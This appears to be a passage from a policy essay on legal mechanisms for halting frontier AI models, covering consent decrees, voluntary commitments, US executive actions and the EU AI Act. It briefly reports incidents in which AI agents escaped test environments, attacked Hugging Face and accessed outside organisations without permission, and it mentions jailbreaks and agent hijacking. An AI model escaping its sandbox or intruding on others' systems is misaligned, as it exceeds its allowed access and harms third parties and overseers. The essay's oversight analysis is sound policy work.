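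In January 2025 the Supreme Court also upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The justices recounted the failed negotiations but briefly dismissed the draft agreement, along with several other alternatives to the law, because these did not change their analysis. They stressed that their decision was narrow. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, gave weight to the years of negotiation and thought the government had good grounds for finding the alternatives inadequate. He also approved of the Court's refusal to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers had not been allowed to see.

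These rulings show that a company's offer of a detailed agreement does not oblige the government to accept it or stop Congress from imposing something harsher. The judges never had to decide whether a signed agreement would have bound the government.

### Whether an agreement can bind the state

The TikTok draft would have bound the government very little. ByteDance and TikTok would have given up their existing claims over the 2020 order and any right to damages under the agreement. The government would have kept its immunity from suit and all its other enforcement powers, so officials could have honoured every clause and still used another statute to close the service. Disputes would have gone to federal courts in Washington, but TikTok would have had few promises to enforce there.

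The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Authority of the United States to Enter Settlements* (1999) that the Attorney General may sign a settlement limiting how the executive branch uses a power that Congress gave it, unless a statute forbids this. The executive cannot use a settlement to give up powers that come directly from the Constitution, such as the President's power to pardon. A court can enforce the government's promise unless the promise is too vague to apply.

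Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act. On this reasoning, the government could promise in a decree not to halt a model below a stated level of danger. Under the opinion, a settlement must respect the ordinary procedures for making rules, but this would be a smaller obstacle here because Congress exempted export controls from most of them. The bar on vague promises favours a measurable trigger. A judge could enforce a promise to act only on jailbreaks above a certain severity score far more easily than a promise to act only on "unacceptable risk".

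| Agreement | How the government enforces it | How the firm could hold the government to it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | Contempt of court | A motion to the same judge, if the decree places clear duties on the government |
| FTC consent order | A lawsuit for civil penalties | Almost no way, since the duties fall on the firm |
| Mitigation agreement | Fines, court orders or a forced sale | A lawsuit, if the contract contains a promise to enforce and leaves the firm a remedy |

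A consent decree therefore restrains the state best of the three, but it has limits. A judge can order an agency to comply and find officials in contempt, though judges very rarely fine or jail them. Government lawyers might argue that in a real emergency the President was using his constitutional powers over defence and foreign affairs, which no settlement can restrict. A decree that bound only Commerce would leave the Pentagon free to act under its own statutes, as it did while Anthropic was negotiating in June. A decree also can't stop Congress from changing the law.

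Officials also have good reasons not to sign. *Why Hold Elections?*, an article by the law professor Michael McConnell cited in the opinion, concerns the use of decrees to protect policies from political change. An administration friendly to a developer could agree to a very high threshold for intervention and leave its successor unable to act. With this sort of problem in mind, Attorney General Edwin Meese required in 1986 that one of the department's top three officials approve any settlement that gave up discretion in this way. Under his policy, if the government broke a settlement made outside a decree, the other side could only revive the original lawsuit, which would do little for a developer whose model was offline.

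### The violation an AI decree could rest on

A court can enter a consent decree only to resolve a real legal dispute, and the terms must stay within the general subject of that dispute. This is a serious obstacle for an AI intervention standard, because a dangerous model is not in itself a violation of federal law.

An export violation would be the most direct basis for an enforceable agreement. FedEx settled with Commerce on that basis, but Anthropic switched its models off on the evening the June order arrived, so there was no obvious breach to settle. Offering clear rules only to developers that had disobeyed an order would also reward disobedience.

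If a developer exaggerated its safeguards, the FTC could use its power over deceptive business practices, as it did with Facebook. That would be difficult in the Fable 5 case because Anthropic said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. An FTC order would also not bind the Commerce Department.

The government could instead be the alleged violator. The Office of Legal Counsel observes that settlements limiting official discretion typically arise when an agency is the defendant. A developer could sue over a halting order and settle in return for a rule about future ones. Anthropic's California case against the Pentagon concerns retaliation and military procurement, so settling it could hardly set Commerce's test for jailbreaks. A suit over the June order would address the right subject, but the courts allow only very narrow challenges to export controls, and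 a judge might decide that nothing remained to resolve once Commerce had lifted the controls.

Congress could avoid these difficulties by passing a statute that authorises the Commerce Department to sign mitigation agreements with AI developers, requires a court to approve them after public comment, and lets either side enforce them. Without such a law, a consent decree would be possible only if a lawsuit happened to cover the same issues.

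### What the clauses would have to say

An AI decree would need duties on both sides for each of the five parts. The figures in this sketch are only examples:

| Part | The developer's duty | The limit on the government |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Report serious jailbreaks within 24 hours | Halt the model only for a jailbreak rated CJS-4, a missed repair deadline or a concealed report |
| Evidence | Give government testers access to the model and its safeguards | Reproduce the jailbreak, and give the developer the results and a day to reply |
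| Decider | Name an executive who certifies compliance | Have the Commerce Secretary sign the order, and bind the other agencies to the same rule |
| Measure | Block the technique within seven days | Leave the model online during the repair unless the danger is critical |
| Restoration | Submit the repair for testing | Test it within three days against a pass mark set in the decree, and lift the order if it passes |

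The triggers include breaches, as in the TikTok draft, and add danger, which would answer part of officials' objection to TikTok's shutdown clause. Officials would also want to act before their tests were complete, so the decree could allow a 72-hour emergency stop that ended automatically unless the testers confirmed the danger. A second stop would need new evidence, so that officials could not renew the first one indefinitely.

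A consent decree needs a separate clause for classified evidence. Officials may have good reason to hide how they learned that someone was exploiting a jailbreak, but a developer can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. The clause could let lawyers with security clearances see the material and argue about it before the judge in private.

The drafters could treat the government's silence as consent to restoring a model, as TikTok's draft did for its supplier policy. If the testers missed their three-day deadline, the developer could put the model back online. Officials would then bear the consequences of their own delay, but if the testing body were understaffed, a dangerous model might return before testing was finished. It would be safer to let Commerce ask the judge for a few more days, with a sworn explanation of what remained to be tested.

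The government would probably insist on a clause for changed circumstances too, as Lutnick did in June. The TikTok draft would have required the companies, but not the agencies, to negotiate new terms in good faith if circumstances changed. An AI decree could require this of both sides and keep the old terms in force until they agreed on new ones or the judge changed them.

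## Voluntary commitments and testing agreements

A government that cannot allege a violation has little basis for a consent decree, but it can still ask a developer for promises. American and British officials have done this with frontier AI developers since 2023. Such promises can be written quickly and don't require a judge or a new law, but they are also easy to abandon. None of the main examples specifies when the state may halt a model.

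### What the promises contain and why firms keep them

A voluntary commitment usually identifies the models it covers and what the developer will do with them, such as testing them for dangerous abilities or protecting their weights from theft. Some also set a level of risk at which the developer will hold a model back. The developer has little reason to volunteer a level at which officials could shut the model down. Officials also have a reason to avoid the subject, because a written level would suggest that they cannot act below it.

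Concern for its reputation can make a firm keep its word, but only if customers, staff or investors can find out when it breaks a promise. A binding contract can also do this, because a customer can sue if the firm breaks it. But governments and AI developers have mostly used memoranda of understanding, which the parties do not normally intend a court to enforce.

The threat of legislation can also make voluntary agreements effective, as in Segerson and Miceli's model of pollution agreements. A firm may keep a promise to show that a law is unnecessary, then lose interest in the promise once the law becomes unlikely.

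A firm may be liable for deception. The FTC can pursue a company that makes false claims about its safeguards, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These rules are more effective against a developer that lies about what it is doing than against one that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it.

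### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. The companies promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
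- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- do research on risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House set no penalties and created no system for monitoring compliance. The companies agreed to test their models but did not name a test result that would prevent a model's release, and they gave the government no part in deciding whether to release one.

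The commitments also covered fewer models than the publicity suggested. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July version applied only to models more powerful than all those then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A signatory had therefore promised nothing about a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

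### How well the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies, using what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every case. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero.

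The results on information sharing show a large gap between joining a discussion and telling a government anything:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Join or create a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Use a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |

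A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a firm may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models of that kind.

The study also could not establish what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten, but they may already have had more of these practices in place. The study is therefore weak evidence that promises to the White House changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment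 and require each company to report its progress, for example after six months.

### Testing agreements with single developers

OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that shared non-public information with the government. Each did so under its own memorandum of understanding, signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute (renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025). The institute would get access to major new models before and after release, do joint research with the companies and suggest safety improvements. It could not order a company to accept its suggestions or to delay a release.

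A voluntary testing agreement can get a flaw fixed quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent in about half of attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

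Nobody needed a halting order in that case because OpenAI accepted the finding. In June 2026, however, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the flaw in Fable 5 was serious. The memoranda, as the institute announced them, offered no way to settle such a disagreement. A more useful testing agreement would name someone to repeat the disputed test and set out what each side must do while waiting for the result.

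Britain has signed memoranda with individual developers, including Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These cover much more than safety. Depending on the company, ministers hoped for better public services, investment in data centres or new tools for British scientists. Each developer also agreed to work with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, on the capabilities and risks of its models. The memoranda are not legally binding and do not provide for withdrawing a model.

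Through its cooperation with Anthropic, the institute gained access to Fable 5 and helped test it before launch. But when Lutnick barred all foreign nationals from the model, British users lost it along with everyone else, and the British government's memorandum with Anthropic could not restrain the US government.

### Promises to hold back a model

In a few voluntary commitments, developers say when they will stop. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risk. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

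That is close to a trigger, but the company sets the threshold, tests the model and decides whether the model has exceeded it. The companies also promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this, but eight of the twenty had not done so by November 2025.

Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set of safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

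Anthropic dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026, when it released version 3.0 of the policy. It argued mainly that if one company paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a board member defended the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

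Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pause with a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports that outsiders may review, and industry-wide recommendations. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

Critics of voluntary commitments worry that the same competition could lower standards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow. The paper compares several kinds of AI governance on six measures and rates laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in its sample, failing on four measures. One of its criticisms is that companies can revise their commitments unilaterally.

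Anthropic's argument is a good one against an unconditional pause by one company, but it is less convincing as a reason to give up a fixed trigger altogether, since a developer could promise to pause at a stated level of danger if its main rivals did the same. The episode also shows that a promise to stop is most expensive when a dangerous model is also commercially valuable, which is when the public most needs the company to keep its promise. A state could remove much of this general weakness in voluntary commitments by applying one intervention standard to all the competitors within its reach.

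### How the promises change

Companies often weaken their commitments without clearly saying so. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks, coding 710 commitments across 12 revisions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, moved to another document or disappeared.

Companies explained eight of the revisions. Zhu checked whether someone who read only the explanation would learn about each change. For 64% of the changes, the reader would not learn what had happened to the commitment, and for 30% the explanation did not even mention the general subject. Companies left out weakenings more often (70%) than strengthenings (52%).

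Anthropic's version 3.0 contained 86 such changes, counting new commitments. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral promises, but by Zhu's count it did not clearly identify 58 of the changes. One of those 58 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for this one.

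Another of Zhu's examples concerns government testing. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version left outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and the company did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes. A government that relies on such a promise could lose its access and not notice until it next asked for a model.

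Other researchers need to confirm these figures. Zhu designed the coding scheme and settled the disputed cases alone. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks. Their codes often differed on whether an explanation had fully or only partly identified a change. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment was more consistent when different models did the coding.

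### Executive Order 14409

President Trump began his second term by removing federal constraints on AI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, largely because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the voluntary process the order created, in which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury and the National Security Agency share responsibility for the classified testing, while the Commerce Department has only a consultative role. The order also set up a clearinghouse through which developers and operators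 of essential services can find and repair software flaws.

An executive order directs federal agencies, so it could not by itself require a private developer to take part. Trump also expressly stated in the order that it did not create mandatory licensing. He had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day review because he thought it would hold back innovation, and Sacks reportedly dropped his opposition once the review was shortened to 30 days.

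The process gives officials evidence about a model but does not specify how they should act on it. The Brennan Center asks what would happen if the testers had not finished after 30 days, or if they and the developer disagreed about a repair. Because the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order supplied the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that officials had worked out the details over the summer and kept them private.

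Anthropic released Fable 5 seven days after Trump signed the order. The agencies had not yet built the testing process, and a full 30-day review starting on June 2 would have lasted until July. It is therefore unclear what officials thought Anthropic should have done to honour the order. The Commerce Department, which halted the model, was also not one of the three departments responsible for testing.

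### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Several of their companies had recently disclosed that models had broken into outside systems during tests.

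Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which calls for four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that the models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
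3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

The document creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the layers as things companies "should" establish. According to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but announced no way of enforcing it.

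The four layers give the government no role. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and the published terms do not require anyone to inform a federal agency about a dangerous model. They also set no deadline for repairs and no risk level at which a company must withdraw a model. The six companies promised the government less than Anthropic had on its own in June, when it offered officials early access and notice of significant jailbreaks. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

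The signatories disagreed about how much they had accomplished. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Outside the administration, Londono wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute that the plan was in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

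Sacks responded to the complaint about enforcement by saying existing security laws would punish companies that neglected the problem. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. OpenAI's experience supports both sides. In July its agents escaped a testing area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the resulting class action relies on an existing California computer-crime law. But the lawsuit came too late to prevent that attack, though it could make other developers more careful.

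The second and third layers could still make deception easier to prove. A company that announces an independent audit makes a factual claim, and a regulator can check whether the audit took place. The FTC is the federal agency best placed to act on a false claim. Duball noted that Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but the agency's legal powers do not depend on his list.

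### Whether a promise made under threat is voluntary

A developer can lawfully refuse to join the testing process in Executive Order 14409. Critics argue that this freedom means little while officials can halt the developer's model under a different law. The Brennan Center says developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they release a model without the government's approval. Kessler's July testimony about developers that bypass the voluntary process nearly confirmed this risk.

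The cost of a shutdown indicates how much pressure a developer is under to take part in testing. The hypothetical developer discussed earlier would lose $1.2 billion in a 60-day shutdown, or $20 million a day. If government testing delayed its launch by three days, joining would cost $60 million and would save money if it reduced the chance of a shutdown by more than five percentage points. If testing took the full 30 days, joining would cost $600 million and the reduction would have to exceed 50 points. A developer can keep the delay short by giving the government the model while still running its own tests, so even a modest threat of a shutdown may be enough to make it take part.

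The administration replies that it has chosen cooperation over regulation. It can point to the disclaimer of licensing and to Trump's decision to shorten the review. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, when the White House presented the Joint Commitment, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks's account of the June shutdown is that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak. If that is right, the shutdown order was a response to a security problem, not a penalty for staying out of a voluntary scheme.

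The reply is reasonable for the Joint Commitment, in which the companies promised the government almost nothing and the government threatened no particular sanction. Kessler's testimony makes the reply weaker for the testing process. Officials could support their position by taking no action against a developer that skipped the review and released a model with no serious flaw. If they halted such a model, the process would amount to licensing.

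A commitment made under threat can still be worthwhile, since the prospect of a law can lead polluters to accept agreements that benefit the public. But companies facing a proposed law can usually read a draft and argue about it before they decide what to offer. Congress could also pass a licensing statute that gives applicants deadlines, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. AI developers face a government power with no published criteria for its use, and they have none of these protections because their cooperation is officially voluntary.

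Commerce could offset some of this by promising, in a testing agreement, not to halt a model that had completed the 30-day review unless new evidence showed a danger the testers had missed. A court might not enforce that promise, but the promise would give developers a better reason to hand over their models than fear of the consequences of refusing.

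## Industry codes that bind a whole sector

The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026 accepted common terms, but no regulator can enforce them. The European Union has tied its code of practice to a law, the AI Act, which places legal duties on every developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. The code sets out one way to meet those duties, and a developer that refuses to sign it still has them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also have a model withdrawn, or settle with its developer by making that one company's promises legally binding.

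### How the European code was written

Article 56 of the AI Act makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for getting codes written. The office may invite developers and national regulators to take part, and academics, civil society groups and other companies may help. The Commission then assesses whether the code covers the duties in the Act, considering the opinion of a board of member states' representatives, and publishes its assessment. If no adequate code was ready by August 2, 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. Developers therefore negotiated under a threat much like the one in Segerson and Miceli's pollution model.

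Drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote successive drafts, and participants commented in writing. The chairs asked for comments on the third draft by March 30, 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The EU AI Act set a deadline of May 2 for the finished code, but the Commission didn't publish it until July 10. The Commission confirmed the code as adequate by August 1, a day before the developers' duties took effect.

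The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. Its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a danger that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread across the EU. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Any developer can work out in advance whether its model will cross this threshold. Crossing it brings extra duties but does not permit the Commission to halt the model.

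The safety chapter comes closer to an intervention standard. A signatory must assess its models for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It must define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and hold back, restrict or withdraw a model that exceeds the acceptable levels. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office by fixed deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The developer still chooses the acceptable level, as under the Seoul commitments. A later version of the code could narrow that choice for cyber risks by adopting a common measure, such as the draft jailbreak scale.

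### Who signed, and what signing changes

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the code as "overreach", TechInformed reported. No Chinese company was among the first signatories.

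Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta would still have to comply with the Act (Euronews, 2025). The US government also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

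A signatory can rely on the code to show that it meets its legal duties. For any part of the code it hasn't signed, a developer must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for every part. The Commission says that signing reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty, and Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

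Following the code gives a developer limited legal protection. Its text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A formal European technical standard would give more protection, because the Commission would have to presume that a developer following it was complying.

In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus further weakened the code's legal status. It removed the Commission's power under the original Act to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have extended the code to companies that had refused to sign. Legislators explained on EUR-Lex that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need such approval. The Commission can still impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate. The Act therefore binds the whole sector, while the code gives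 signatories a simpler way to comply.

### How the Commission can withdraw a model

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026. A case against a developer could go through five steps:

1. The Commission asks for documents and information, and sets a deadline.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office tests the model or appoints independent experts to do so.
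3. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.
4. The Commission asks the developer to take a particular measure.
5. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how officials can test a model. They can demand as much access to its weights and source code as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record their tests. American testers depend on what a developer agrees to provide.

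The European Commission's text of *Article 93* covers the measures. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a developer to:

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if testing has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 93 requires a prior evaluation and a serious concern before the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, but its clause on withdrawal adds no condition of its own. Taken literally, this means the Commission needs less justification to remove a model than to have it repaired. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires officials to choose the mildest measure that will work. Still, developers can't tell from the article what level of danger would lead to a recall.

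Under Article 93, the European Commission "may request" each measure, but its *Article 101* allows fines for a developer that ignores the request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, that would be €1.2 billion.

The developer has procedural rights that Anthropic lacked in June. The Commission must explain its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The EU's Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* shows. EU courts usually take more than a year to decide such a case, so a developer that wanted its model back quickly would have to ask the judges to suspend the measure in the meantime.

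The procedural rules, in force since August 10, also let the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure. It must first find a risk of serious damage that makes the matter urgent, and an apparent breach of the Act. Lutnick did not have to find any breach before he acted against Fable 5. A developer could challenge the interim power because the Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention it.

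| Part of the standard | European rules | June 2026 export order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Necessary and appropriate"; for interim measures, urgency and an apparent breach | "Unacceptable risk" |
| Evidence | Compulsory access for testing, written reasons and a right to reply | No duty to test or to share findings |
| Decider | The Commission, with full court review | The Commerce Secretary, with very narrow court review |
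| Measure | Compliance, repair, restriction, withdrawal or recall | A licence requirement |
| Restoration | No stated test for the return of a withdrawn model | A licence application, or negotiation |

The European rules are much better on evidence and review, and only slightly better on the trigger.

### A negotiation inside a public rule

The AI Act also allows a deal with a single developer. During the structured dialogue, a developer whose model has systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and declare that it has "no further grounds for action".

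If Amazon had taken its report on Fable 5 to Brussels, the AI Office could have asked Anthropic for its test results and tried the technique itself. Anthropic could have offered its new classifier and a promise to report later bypasses, and the Commission could have made both legally binding without taking the model offline. This would still have been a negotiation between one company and one authority, as it was in Washington.

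But the law would have settled several matters before the talks began. Every other developer of a model with systemic risk would have had the same underlying duties and could have asked for the same treatment. The commitments would have had to reduce a systemic risk, so Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power for shared government priorities would not obviously have qualified. Anthropic would also have received a formal decision closing the matter, whereas Lutnick reserved the power to start again in his letter to the company.

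That decision would not have been final. The Commission can reopen proceedings for a fine if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the risks from the model change significantly. These grounds are more specific than Lutnick's "if circumstances changed", though the regulation lists them only as examples.

The general rule also does not remove the imbalance in bargaining power. EU competition law has a procedure similar to Article 93 of the AI Act. In a 2010 case about the diamond companies De Beers and Alrosa, the Court of Justice held that a firm offering commitments under that procedure may knowingly give up more than the Commission could have imposed on it. If the court took the same view of the AI Act, a developer afraid of a recall might agree to terms that no other developer had to meet. Unlike Article 93, competition law requires the Commission to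 publish a summary of the commitments and give outsiders a month to comment before it accepts them.

The Digital Omnibus created another route to binding commitments, for products such as ChatGPT that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments offered this way and give reasons for rejecting inadequate ones. If a company breaks a binding commitment, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day until it complies.

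### Use of the powers since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office wanted to know how developers prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside testers, and how they monitored use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

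OpenAI and Anthropic were among those questioned. The requests followed the Hugging Face attack and another incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Even if it does, withdrawing a model from the market would be a poor remedy for an accident during a developer's internal tests, because the developer could keep running the model on its own computers.

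On September 11, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases". It had not previously raised a recall in public over particular incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it had not announced any measure under Article 93 or made any developer's commitments binding, so nobody yet knows how it will interpret "necessary and appropriate". It may also lack the staff to handle several difficult cases at once. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

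### A code without penalties in the chemical industry

Other industries have used codes long enough to show results. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management practices that every member had to adopt. Members reported their own progress, nobody from outside checked the reports, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

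The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. They then compared the programme's members with chemical companies that had not joined.

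Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to be members. The industry became cleaner during those years, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that a code without penalties can attract poor performers, who gain from its good name without changing much.

The study is limited because the companies supplied the emissions figures and the programme may have raised expectations for non-members too, which would hide some of its benefit. But a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, reached an even less favourable result. They adjusted for differences between the companies that joined and those that did not, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The association introduced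 outside certification in the 2000s, after the period that King and Lenox studied.

### Peer pressure among nuclear operators

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. The institute sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff on loan from other operators, spends roughly two weeks watching how people work and then grades the plant.

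In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why companies took the grades seriously. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close the whole industry. At an annual meeting, the institute's president told the chief executives their plants' grades in front of their peers. A bad grade could also raise a plant's insurance costs. Because the operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, they could help a weak plant without losing customers to it.

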